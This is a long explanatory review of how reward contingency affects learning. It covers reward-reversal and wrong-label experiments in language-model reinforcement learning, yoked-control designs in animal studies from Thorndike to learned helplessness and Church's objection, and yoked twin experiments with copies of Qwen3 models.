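These nearly flat results are not evidence for a repetition effect. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that weaker contingency slows learning without changing the final score, as long as J stays above zero and nothing holds the model close to its original version. Lv and colleagues' runs had levelled off by 150 steps, so comparing peak scores would miss much of any difference in speed. Rad and colleagues' runs may have stopped before reaching a common ceiling, which would explain why their final scores followed the dose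 so closely. Measuring the rate of improvement early in training would be a more sensitive test.

The result at zero contingency is more informative about repetition. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' experiment and collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment, whereas Shao and colleagues saw a large gain with coin-toss rewards. Repeated training without contingency was therefore not enough to improve the first two models, although it might have changed behaviours that the researchers did not measure.

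One benefit of reversing whole groups rather than individual rewards is that, for a given set of rollouts, it changes only the signs of the advantages and keeps their sizes and the number of updates the same. Reversing individual rewards can create updates from groups that would otherwise produce none. If all 16 answers are correct and each reward has a 10% chance of reversal, 81% of such groups get mixed rewards, and the update then penalises some correct answers at random. This may help explain a result that *Checking the Checkers* reports from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing a larger share of whole groups did.

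But at a dose of 50%, reversing whole groups causes more drift in correctness than permuting rewards within each group, because each mixed group pushes either entirely towards correct answers or entirely away from them. In groups of 16, the drift is about four times as large. Lv and colleagues used four rollouts per question and a different training algorithm, so this figure does not apply directly to their experiment, but drift could have contributed to the collapse they observed.

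### Increasing the share of wrong labels

Wrong labels weaken contingency less evenly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the labels. They tested two kinds of replacement: text the model was unlikely to produce, and wrong answers from its current rollouts. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, on which the model averaged 24.8% before training.

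| Problems with wrong labels | Labels the model was unlikely to produce | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The first kind of label mostly removes updates, while the second rewards wrong answers. At 90%, both runs had correct labels for only 80 problems, but one gained 11.4 points and the other lost 3.1, so the shortage of correct labels cannot explain the difference. The relationship is less clear at lower percentages, and small differences between these scores are weak evidence.

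Yang and colleagues also found that, with half the labels wrong, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on problems with correct and incorrect labels. They attribute this to shared weights, through which updates from correctly labelled problems also improve answers to the mislabelled ones, even though correct answers to those are never rewarded. Comparing the two sets of problems within one run would therefore understate the importance of contingency, so each dose needs its own run.

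The actual share of wrong labels can also differ from the intended share. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as labels, 16.4% of them were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise them. With verified wrong labels, average scores were 1.5 points below clean training when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points below when all of them were. Five modified versions of the training algorithm did no better than GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

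The loss at 100% is surprisingly small compared with the collapse at 90% reported by Yang and colleagues, possibly because their wrong labels kept changing to match the model's current mistakes and so continued to reward answers the model was producing. A fixed label stops producing updates once the model stops giving that answer.

Training reward can fail to show the effect of making rewards depend less on correctness. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, gave wrong labels to between 0% and 90% of prompts. When they trained a Llama model on mathematics, its training reward followed almost the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels, but its performance on new problems deteriorated once at least half the labels were wrong. The model could apparently memorise the labels it received, as in the image experiments of 2017, so the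 difference appeared only on new problems.

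## Yoked controls in animal learning

The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied learning in cats and later in people, at first held that practice and reward both strengthen behaviour. *Educational Psychology* (Thorndike, 1921) explained learning by laws of readiness, exercise and effect. Under the law of exercise, a connection between a situation and a response strengthens with use and weakens with disuse. Under the law of effect, a response that brings satisfaction becomes more likely when the situation recurs.

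Thorndike's best-known experiments could not separate practice from reward. Structural Learning's *Thorndike's Theory of Learning* reports that one cat took 160 seconds to escape a puzzle box on its first attempt and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth. Food was available after each escape, so every repetition of the right response was also rewarded.

Around 1930 Thorndike tested repetition without reward. He had people draw lines of a requested length hundreds of times with their eyes closed, without telling them how close they came. They did not become more accurate, and the lengths they drew most often at the start did not come to replace the others. The policy-gradient formula also predicts this, on average, for a model that trains on its own samples with uninformative rewards. Thorndike gave up the idea that mere repetition strengthens a response, although statistical models of choice still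 include a separate term for repetition.

Another of Thorndike's experiments showed why removing reward altogether is not enough. Time's *Education* describes students who answered a series of nonsense questions and heard the word "right" after some answers. They remembered those answers best, followed by the answers just before and after them, which they remembered better than more distant ones. A reward can therefore apparently affect nearby behaviour that did not produce it. To isolate the effect of contingency, an experimenter needs a comparison group that still receives rewards.

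### One partner in control

In the yoked design, the experimenter pairs animals and randomly picks one of each pair as the master. The master's responses determine when food or shock starts or stops. The other animal, the yoked partner, receives the same outcomes at the same times, whatever it does.

Unlike permuted rewards, a yoked control matches the number, size and timing of outcomes throughout training. It does not match behaviour, because the yoked animal responds as it likes and may end up practising something quite different.

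The yoked partner also does not learn which responses fail. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* raises this problem about experiments that reward pigeons for varying their sequences of pecks. A master pigeon that repeats itself goes unrewarded, and withholding reward is known to make behaviour more variable. Its yoked partner can repeat one sequence indefinitely and still receive food now and then. The two birds therefore differ in their experience of failure as well as in whether variation is rewarded, although the reward contingency itself produces the failures.

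### Dogs that could not end a shock

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, used yoking to study the after-effects of having no control. They strapped two groups of dogs into a harness and gave each dog 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, but the panel did nothing for the yoked group. A third group, the normal group, was not put in the harness.

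A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box with a barrier across the middle. Jumping the barrier within ten seconds of a warning signal prevented the shock, and jumping later ended it. Each group had eight dogs.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 |
| Normal | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 |
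| Yoked | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 |

A week later, five of the six yoked dogs that had failed still did not escape a single shock. The escape group had received as much shock in the harness as the yoked group, an average total of 226 seconds, but performed about as well as dogs that had received none, so shock alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

Two details slightly weaken the comparison. Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel, but they could not identify the equivalent dogs in the yoked group. This probably did not create the result, because one of the two later escaped normally in the box, and even if both had failed there, the escape group's failure rate would have been 2 in 10. The yoking was also looser than later descriptions suggest. Each shock in the yoked group lasted for the escape group's average on that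 trial, so no dog had an individual partner.

The groups also differed in what they practised, since yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks while the escape group continued. The test required jumping, so practice at pressing is unlikely to have helped directly, but a general habit of staying active under shock might have carried over.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did would end the shock. The theory became known as learned helplessness. Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed it half a century later in *Learned helplessness at fifty*, arguing that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock and that animals learn they have control, which overcomes the passivity.

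The results in the table fit both accounts. If the escape group does as well as the normal group, the shocks may have done it no harm, or learning to control them may have cancelled the harm. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that they originally looked for the cause in the yoked group because only that group differed from unshocked dogs.

Later work on rats favoured the newer account. Uncontrollable shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Activating those cells with drugs instead of shock has the same effects on behaviour. When a rat learns that it can end the shock, circuits in its prefrontal cortex reduce this activity. However, rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less on a wheel whether or not they can end the shocks. Researchers therefore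 have to make a separate yoked comparison for each behaviour.

A second experiment in the 1967 study had already suggested that control is protective. Dogs that first learned to escape in the box went on escaping there after a session of inescapable shock in the harness. Dogs that first received shocks of the same length in the box, but could not stop them by jumping, became passive. In both accounts, the contingency between response and outcome makes the difference, but the accounts differ on which animals it changed.

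### Church's objection

Three years before the dog experiment, the psychologist Russell Church argued that a yoked design can produce a difference between masters and partners even when neither has learned anything about contingency. His argument depends on animals differing in how strongly outcomes affect them.

Suppose that rewards only make some animals more active. A sensitive animal responds 2.5 times a minute, plus 0.75 times for every reward it receives per minute, regardless of what produced the reward. An insensitive animal always responds twice a minute. Each time a master responds, it and its partner each receive one reward.

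A sensitive master starts at 2.5 responses a minute. These earn 2.5 rewards, which raise its rate to about 4.4. The extra rewards raise it to 5.8, and so on until it settles at 10, where 2.5 + 0.75 × 10 = 10. An insensitive master stays at 2. A sensitive partner's extra responses earn no rewards, so they don't raise its rate further. It responds 10 times a minute if its master is sensitive and 2.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 times if its master is insensitive. Random assignment makes the four possible pairings equally likely.

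| Master | Partner | Master's rate | Partner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 10 | 2 |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 2 | 4 |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 6 | 4.5 |

Masters and partners receive the same rewards, an average of 6 a minute, and half the animals in each group are sensitive to them. Masters still respond a third more often, because their rewards go mostly to sensitive animals, while the partners' rewards are equally likely to go to either kind.

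Let s be an animal's sensitivity (0.75 or 0) and r its reward rate. In both groups, the average response rate equals the average of the two starting rates, 2.25, plus the average of s × r. For partners, s and r are independent, so the average of s × r is the product of their averages, 0.375 × 6 = 2.25. For masters, it is (0.75 × 10 + 0 × 2)/2 = 3.75. The difference between the groups, 1.5, is again a covariance, in this case that of s and r among the masters.

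Adding pairs does not remove the gap, because the gap is systematic, not a result of small samples. The master's rate minus its partner's has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.8 across pairs. With 10 pairs the standard error is 1.2, so the gap could be mistaken for chance. With 100 pairs the standard error is 0.38, and the experimenter would wrongly report a highly significant effect of contingency.

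Pairing equally sensitive animals would remove this particular gap, because the rates within each pair would be equal. But an experimenter rarely knows an animal's sensitivity in advance, and no two animals match as exactly as two copies of one model.

Matching the animals perfectly does not remove the bias, because an animal's sensitivity can vary from moment to moment. Suppose two identical animals each spend half their time sensitive and half insensitive, on independent schedules, and each state lasts long enough for their rates to settle. All four rows of the table then occur within a single pair, and the averages over time are again 6 and 4.5. Church also identified a third source of bias, variation in the effect of the consequence itself.

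The objection also applies to training with shocks. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains the asymmetry in experiments where an insect avoids shock by moving its leg. The shocks stop for both insects when the trained insect makes the right movement, but continue for both when only the yoked insect makes it. The timing of the shocks therefore tends to favor the trained insect, whether or not it has learned anything.

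### Replies and tests

Maier and Seligman (1976) dismissed the objection in a footnote to *Learned Helplessness*. They wrote that Church had criticised the yoked group as a control group, whereas in their research it was the experimental group and the others were the controls. But renaming the groups does not change how outcomes are matched with the animals' sensitivities. Costello pointed out in 1978 that the animals harmed most might be sensitive ones that received long shocks because their masters were slow to react, and this combination can arise only in the yoked group.

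Basing the shocks on the escape group's average, as in the dog experiment, does not solve the problem either. In the example, if every partner received the masters' average of 6 rewards a minute, sensitive partners would respond 7 times a minute and insensitive ones twice, so their average would still be 4.5.

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, tested Costello's version on chicks one or two days old. Each master chick could end a shock by jumping onto a perch, and two yoked chicks received the same shocks. A day later, in a different apparatus, yoked chicks failed to escape on 53% of trials, masters on 21% and unshocked chicks on 3%. Job reasoned that if the pattern of shocks caused the failures, two chicks yoked to the same master should perform similarly, but their escape times were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.02).

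This is weaker evidence than it looks, because chicks with the same master can still differ in sensitivity. In Church's example, the rates of two partners with the same master correlate at only 0.21, and nine pairs of chicks are far too few to distinguish that from zero. The size of the effect is more persuasive. Job calculated that the bias should appear in at most half of the pairings, but 16 of the 18 yoked chicks showed the deficit. Job also kept a master that had hardly ever escaped, which avoided the selective exclusion in the dog experiment. These results count against one explanation of helplessness but, as Job says, do not refute Church's original argument. Job did not test moment-to-moment variation.

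In another case, the bias seems to explain the whole effect. Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, studied 228 rabbits in avoidance training, where a blink could prevent a shock. Earlier work had found that people who could avoid a puff of air by blinking learned to blink more than their yoked partners. Cormier tried several ways of exposing the bias, including matching the animals beforehand and yoking rabbits to themselves, and concluded that it accounted for the difference between avoidance and yoked rabbits. Blinking may be especially prone to this bias because a signal followed by a shock can make an animal blink even when blinking doesn't prevent the shock, so the number and pattern of shocks affect the response directly.

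Some experimenters try to equalise sensitivity. *Metaplasticity and behavior*, which reviews learning in the spinal cord, describes rats that received leg shocks they either could or could not control. Before the final test, the researchers adjusted the shock for each rat until it produced an equally strong leg movement. Rats that had lacked control still failed to learn. Weaker reactions during the test therefore cannot explain the failure, but the adjustment came too late to correct any mismatch during the original training.

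Other researchers use each animal as its own yoked partner. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, eight mice pressed a lever that delivered food and, on every eighth press, a shock. The researchers recorded the timing of each mouse's shocks and replayed them while the same mouse used a second lever, where pressing did not affect the shocks. If shocks reduce pressing in general, mice should avoid both levers equally, but if it matters that pressing causes the shock, they should mainly avoid the first. This design removes differences between animals, but a replayed shock can still arrive when the mouse is unusually sensitive to it.

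Church later reviewed the reactions and still concluded that the flaws are serious, that they undermine inferences about contingency, and that no modification of the yoked design can correct them. Even so, not every yoked difference is false. Bias arises only when animals vary in sensitivity and the outcomes affect the measured behaviour without any learning about contingency. Where this variation and this direct effect are both small, or the observed difference is much larger than they could produce, contingency remains the better explanation.

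### Truly random outcomes

Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, proposed a control that does not require a yoked partner. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock, and the animal's behavior affects neither. The contingency is therefore between the outcome and the signal rather than a response.

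The controls in use at the time did more than remove the contingency between signal and shock. Presenting only the signal, for example, also removed the shocks. The most popular alternative presented both but never close together, which made the contingency negative because the signal then predicted a period without shock. The difference between conditioned animals and this kind of control group therefore combines the effects of a positive and a negative contingency, and an experimenter cannot tell how much each contributes. Deliberately wrong labels create the same problem in model training.

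Rescorla's truly random control schedules the signal and the outcome independently. Two timers with the same settings can run at once, one for tones and one for shocks, so the average number of each and the typical intervals between them match those of the conditioned group. Some shocks follow tones by chance, but a shock is no more or less likely after a tone than at any other time.

Critics could object that the chance pairings of tone and shock in a random schedule might themselves condition the animal. Rescorla replied that this objection assumes learning depends on the number of pairings. If learning depends on contingency instead, shocks without a tone offset the pairings, and the random schedule is the zero point between positive and negative contingencies.

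Rescorla (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that researchers had not explicitly separated pairing from contingency before then. Later experiments found that random schedules can produce some associative learning. Rescorla had allowed for behaviour to change in the control group, and defined the effect of contingency as the difference from whatever the random schedule produces. The random schedule is therefore still a useful baseline, but researchers cannot assume that animals learn nothing under it.

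Church's bias does not arise in Rescorla's setting, because the experimenter determines the outcomes for both groups, but it does arise when the trained group earns its outcomes. In that case, a random schedule that matches the masters' average reward rate produces the same 4.5 responses a minute as yoking, and the same false difference between the groups.

Hoover and Deitchman (1972), in *Yoked Control Versus Random Reinforcement*, tested a yoked control and a random control on twelve students, four to a group. Each student said 100 words, one at a time. From the 16th word to the 85th, the experimenter said "Mmm-hmm" to students in the first group after any word beginning with a vowel. Each yoked student heard it at the same positions as a student in the first group, whatever the word. Each student in the random group heard it equally often but at random positions.

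Over the last 15 words, when nobody received a reward, the median number of vowel words was 2.50 in the vowel group and 1.16 in both control groups. The vowel group differed significantly from each control group, but the control groups did not differ from each other. Hoover and Deitchman suggest that yoking may have no advantage over random rewards.

Groups of four are too small to establish that. A two-sided rank test on two groups of this size gives a p-value below 0.05 only if everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other, so it would miss most real differences. The agreement also doesn't answer Church's objection, because the vowel group determined how many rewards all three groups received, and any bias from a mismatch in that number would have affected both controls. The comparison does suggest that the exact positions of the rewards made no large difference in this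 task.

### Weakening the contingency

In contingency degradation, an animal first learns to earn a reward, and the experimenter then also delivers the same reward without requiring a response. Rats in Hammond's experiment had been pressing steadily for water. They pressed much less once water became as likely without a press as with one, even though presses still produced water as often as before.

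Free rewards also make animals less hungry or thirsty, which alone could reduce pressing. *Controlling one's world* describes a check for this in primates that touched a screen for juice. In one session, the free juice was the same kind the animal could earn, which weakened the contingency. In another, it was a different kind, which left the contingency for the earned juice intact. An animal that had drunk enough should respond less in both sessions, whereas one sensitive to the contingency should respond less mainly in the first.

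The schedule of rewards can reduce Church's bias. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, one group of mice could earn a food pellet about once a minute by pressing a lever, and a second group received pellets at the same average rate regardless of whether they pressed. On the first group's schedule, a mouse that presses many times a minute earns hardly more than one that presses a few times, so its sensitivity has little effect on its reward rate. If all the animals in Church's example received one reward a minute, sensitive ones would respond 3.25 times and insensitive ones twice, whether or not they had earned the rewards, and the gap between animals that earned rewards and their yoked controls would disappear.

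Repetition is harder to hold constant because the animal responds less often, and so practises less, once the contingency weakens. Any later difference between the groups may come partly from that reduced practice.

### Rewarding opposite responses

An experimenter can also do without a yoked group by rewarding opposite responses in two groups. One group might get food for pressing a left lever and the other for pressing a right lever. If food merely makes animals more active, pressing should rise on both levers in both groups. If each group comes to favour the lever that gives it food, increased activity alone cannot explain the result.

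Willner's cockroach experiment comes close to this design. Each headless cockroach hung above a dish of salt water with one leg just touching the surface. In the lifting task, the insect received shocks whenever the leg was in the water, and in the lowering task, whenever it was out. During the first 15 minutes of training, the leg was in the water for an average of 7.3 seconds a minute in the easier version of the lifting task and 39.7 seconds a minute in the lowering task.

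Shock alone makes a cockroach lift its leg, so a difference between trained and yoked insects in the lifting task might have come from that reflex and Church's bias. The lowering task required the opposite movement, and trained insects still kept the leg in the water 19.1 seconds more per minute than their yoked partners. But the two tasks were separate experiments, and the insects in the lowering task had first received 30 shocks to make them raise the leg. Fifteen minutes after training, Willner found no sign that the insects remembered the correct position. The contingency had changed where they held the leg, but this could happen without lasting learning if shocks keep a leg moving until it reaches a position where the shocks stop.

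Rewarding opposite responses in the two groups removes the bias only if rewards increase both responses equally in each animal. Suppose any reward makes half the animals press the left lever more and the other half press the right lever more, whichever lever produced it. With the numbers from Church's example, the animals press the left lever an average of 6 times a minute when that lever produces the rewards. When the right lever produces them, the half whose left pressing increases with reward earn only 2 rewards a minute and press left 4 times, while the other half press left twice, for an average of 3. The groups differ in the expected direction even though no animal has learned which lever works. A schedule that keeps the reward rate nearly constant also protects against this, so the strongest version of the design combines opposite responses with equal reward rates in both groups.

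## Yoked controls with neural networks

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that one moved around by itself and the other was carried along. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten that moved itself developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used the same arrangement with artificial agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In 2026, Schulz yoked two copies of a language model and varied the link between an action and its reward, which the passive-learning experiment had left unchanged.

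### Learning from another agent's data

In the experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues, an active agent played an Atari video game and trained on its own experience. A passive agent with the same architecture but different random starting weights trained on the same batches of that experience in the same order. The passive agent played only when the researchers measured its score.

Both agents learned values instead of a policy, meaning that each network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that its partner learned from successfully. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, on average.

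Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure mainly to actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose a network overestimates the value of steering left at some point in a game. An active agent steers left, does badly and corrects the estimate. A passive agent can't try the move, and the active agent may rarely make it, so the error remains until the passive agent plays for itself. The passive agents did relatively better when the active ones took more random actions. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. A shortage of repetition was not the problem, since additional updates on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse.

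Different starting weights are not the main cause either. In another version, the researchers stopped an agent partway through training and copied it. The original kept playing without further training, while the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started with the same weights as the player, so that the data came from its own initial policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

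These experiments isolate the effect of acting for oneself, but not the effect of contingency, because both agents train on the same records, and each record pairs an action with the reward that followed it. The yoked dogs of Seligman and Maier had a panel that did nothing, whereas the passive agent does not choose actions during training but learns from records of actions that did affect the reward. Its failure shows that two learners can receive the same exposure and the same rewards and still behave quite differently, but it is therefore not evidence that learners suffer when rewards do not depend on behaviour.

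Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found a similar gap with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. They used 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. A little experience of its own helped the passive agent here too, and it could match the active agent after interactions equal to 6% of its recorded data.

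Passive training can succeed when the data demonstrate a good strategy. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert that first tested each of five variables and then used the results to raise one of them. The agent received no rewards in training. When it could later run its own tests, it earned close to the maximum reward, even where success depended on a causal link that its training data never contained. Imitating a careful experimenter may require less self-correction than estimating the value of every action.

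A language model can fail when it trains on saved rollouts instead of generating new ones, even if the rollouts come from its own earlier training run. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the rollouts from a training run of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. They then repeated the run from the same starting weights, with the same rollouts, rewards, order and update rule. The copy would have ended up identical to the original if the arithmetic had been perfectly repeatable, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. A standard correction for the mismatch between the two models only delayed the fall to about step 600.

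Very small numerical differences can start this. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how they grow by splitting the expected update for one token into two terms:

expected update = average reward × average push + Cov(reward, push)

The covariance depends on which tokens received the rewards. The mismatch term, which is the average advantage times the average push, is zero when a model trains on its own samples. For the two-answer policy, the average push is the share of A in the data minus the model's probability of A. Suppose that at one point in an output the original model picks A 80% of the time, while the copy now picks it 75% of the time. If outputs that reach this point have an average advantage of −0.5, perhaps because they already contain a mistake, the mismatch term is −0.5 × (0.80 − 0.75) = −0.025. This makes A even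 rarer in the copy and widens the gap between the two models. If the average advantage were positive, the same term would narrow the gap.

A network that trains on outputs it did not choose can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to contingency. A fair yoked comparison requires that either both learners train on outputs they chose themselves or neither does. Schulz ran one experiment of each kind.

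Baum and colleagues, whose 2022 work Schulz cites, used yoking instead to find out which learning algorithm a target learner was using. They made candidate algorithms take the same actions and receive the same observations and rewards as the target. They applied the method to cockatoos solving a mechanical puzzle.

### Twins in a two-turn game

Schulz's first experiment used copies of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in its family. The model played a text game with two turns, answering A or B at each, giving four possible sequences. Schulz first trained the model with 128 supervised updates to answer BA (B, then A) in this game and AB in a second game, then copied it. The copies then went through 64 more updates, each based on eight plays of the first game. Every update also included the same supervised practice at the second game, whatever rewards a copy received.

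The contingent copy in each pair received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after BA and 0.1 after any other sequence, a contingency of 0.8. Each copy sampled its own answers, but the yoked copy received the same reward as the contingent copy on every play, whatever it answered.

Over eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in 634. This difference can't be attributed to the rewards alone, because every copy also lost 0.2 whenever its first answer was B. Schulz included this penalty to represent the effort of pressing the panel in the dog experiment. Without it, nothing a yoked copy did would have had any consequence, and it could not have learned to give B as its first answer less often, as the yoked dogs learned to press less.

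The yoked copies therefore still had a contingency, because their penalties depended on their answers even though their rewards did not. For a yoked copy, BA was worth 0.2 less than AA because its first answer carried a higher penalty. For a contingent copy, BA was worth 0.6 more, with an expected net reward of 0.7 compared with 0.1 for AA. The yoked copies moved to AA, which they gave in 2,369 plays, compared with 23 for the contingent copies.

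The penalty could still affect training when the rewards had no effect. A contingent copy that always answers BA earns all eight rewards in 43% of its updates. Because those rewards are equal, they push neither copy toward or away from any answer, but the penalty still pushes the yoked copy away from B if its first answers vary.

Without the cost, the policy-gradient formula predicts no average push on a yoked copy's answers. The copy could still have drifted, but it would probably have kept more of its initial BA habit. The difference between 4,039 and 634 is therefore much too large an estimate of reward contingency's effect on the trained behaviour. Running the experiment without the cost would give a better estimate.

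### Faster learning afterwards

Schulz mainly wanted to know how fast the copies learned something else later, which he calls their plasticity. After the 64 updates, he kept only each copy's weights and reset the optimiser. He also rescaled the hidden units without changing the networks' outputs, because differences in scale can alter how fast a network trains.

Each copy then learned a version of the game with new answer symbols, in separate runs for each of the four possible target sequences. Its gain was its expected net reward averaged over six points between the first and 32nd updates, minus its expected net reward before the first update. The table compares these gains. The reference copies had only practised the second game and done no reward learning.

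| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | Positive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked, first starting model | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | 8 of 8 pairs |
| Contingent minus yoked, eight new starting models | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 | 8 of 8 models |
| Contingent minus yoked, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 | 4 of 4 models |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 models |
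| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 models |

In the first eight pairs, both twins came close to the maximum after 16 updates, so they differed in speed rather than final performance. The contingent copies' advantage was largest (5.39 points) when the target followed the old BA pattern, where earlier practice could explain it. But they also learned AA and BB faster, although they started behind their twins on both. After four updates they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points in the probability of the correct sequence. The result was weakest for the AB pattern, which every copy had been practising in the second game. With the eight new starting models, the advantage on AB was only 0.61 points, and its interval includes zero.

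The reference copies help to show whether control helped the contingent copies or its absence hurt the yoked copies. The original theory of learned helplessness predicts harm, so the yoked copies should have done worse than the reference copies. They did not, so most of the difference seems to come from control helping the contingent copies. This is less certain than the intervals suggest, because the yoked copies had also learned to avoid the penalty, and the test applied the same penalty to the same first answer. That experience could have helped them enough to hide some of the harm done by the uninformative rewards.

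Schulz also checked whether the contingent copies did better only because they had more favourable starting answers. He built a simplified linear model of each copy from two parts that could be swapped between copies, the copy's answers before the test and the amount by which a training step would change them. Before the copies had trained on the four targets, these models predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the measured advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz kept each twin's starting answers but gave both twins the original model's response to training, the predicted advantage fell to between −1.44 and 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' responses to training reversed the predicted advantage. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from how the weights responded to new training.

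### Church's objection and identical copies

Two copies of a model start out equally sensitive to reward, which removes the first source of Church's bias. Schulz argues that the random draws that separate them afterwards favour neither copy. The argument holds for starting differences, but the bias can also arise from later changes in sensitivity, because only one copy's rewards depend on its own state.

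Something similar can happen in Schulz's first experiment. A contingent copy that answers BA half the time earns a reward on half its plays, so its rewards have a variance of 0.25. Once it always answers BA, the variance falls to 0.09. Rewards that vary more produce larger advantages, and a policy that is split evenly between answers is also the easiest to change. The contingent copy therefore gets its largest advantages when they can change its policy most. Its yoked twin gets advantages of the same size from the rewards, but they are timed to the contingent copy's policy instead of its own. Running more pairs would not average out this difference.

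Any systematic difference between the twins must still come from how the experimenter arranged their rewards and penalties, but it is unclear how the arrangement had its effect. It might have worked through the timing of the rewards, the penalty, or the very different answers that the twins went on to practise. Practice alone may explain much of the effect, since copies that trained on the contingent twins' answers without the rewards showed much of the benefit.

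### The same answers for both twins

In the second experiment, a copy's own answers no longer affect its rewards. Schulz wrote every answer in advance, and both copies trained on the same answers in the same order. In each update, two of the eight plays had the answer BA, and exactly two plays received a reward. The contingent copy's rewards always went to the two BA plays, while the other copy's went to two plays chosen without regard to their answers. The experiment imposed no cost on either copy.

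The update rule computes each play's advantage as its reward minus the average of the other seven rewards. The advantage is therefore 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 for a rewarded play and 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 for an unrewarded one. The last two rows of the table follow from this arithmetic.

| | Contingent copy | Noncontingent copy |
|---|---|---|
| BA plays in 64 updates | 128 of 512 | 128 of 512 |
| Rewards in 64 updates | 128 | 128 |
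| Contingency of reward on BA | 1 | 0 |
| Advantages in each update | two of 0.86, six of −0.29 | two of 0.86, six of −0.29 |
| Total net push on BA | +110 | 0 on average, typically off by about 5 |

This design prevents Church's bias from returning. The bias arises only if a learner's behaviour earns it more rewards when it is more sensitive. In this experiment, Schulz fixed the reward schedule beforehand, so neither copy's behaviour affects its rewards, even if the copy becomes more or less sensitive during training.

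Subtracting the average reward also matters, because the starting model strongly favoured BA but only a quarter of the written answers were BA. Plain rewards of 0 and 1 would have acted as weak SFT on those answers and made the noncontingent copy less likely to answer BA. Schulz's advantages avoid this because they average zero for every answer in that copy.

The later test, which the copies learned by supervised training, had little in common with the game. It had three answer options, required three answers in a row, and used a new prompt format and new symbols. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies' average probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more than their twins' (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45). The difference was positive in all 16 pairs. Because the answers were identical, neither the frequency of any answer nor the number of updates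 can explain the difference.

It is less clear that the contingent copies were more plastic, meaning that they responded more strongly to training. They started the test 2.92 points ahead, and although Schulz subtracts each copy's starting value, a head start can make later gains larger. Suppose one copy starts at 3.7%, the chance of guessing a three-answer sequence, and its twin starts at 6.6%. If training multiplies the odds of the correct sequence by 20 in both, they reach about 43% and 59%. The second copy gains 12 points more, even though both responded equally strongly to the training. These starting levels are invented, but Schulz acknowledges the problem and has no linear forecast for this experiment that could rule it out. The head start must have come from the different rewards, since nothing else differed between the twins. Contingency therefore did change later performance, but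 possibly by giving the copies a better starting point rather than by making them more plastic.

Schulz's second experiment has no reference copies, so some of the 8.67 points may come from harm to the noncontingent twins. All 16 pairs descend from one starting model, so the narrow interval reflects variation between reward schedules, not between models. That model also already gave the rewarded answer. The contingent copy's training therefore agreed with what the model had learned before, while its twin's training often worked against it. If rewarding AA produced the same benefit, that would show that this agreement was not responsible.

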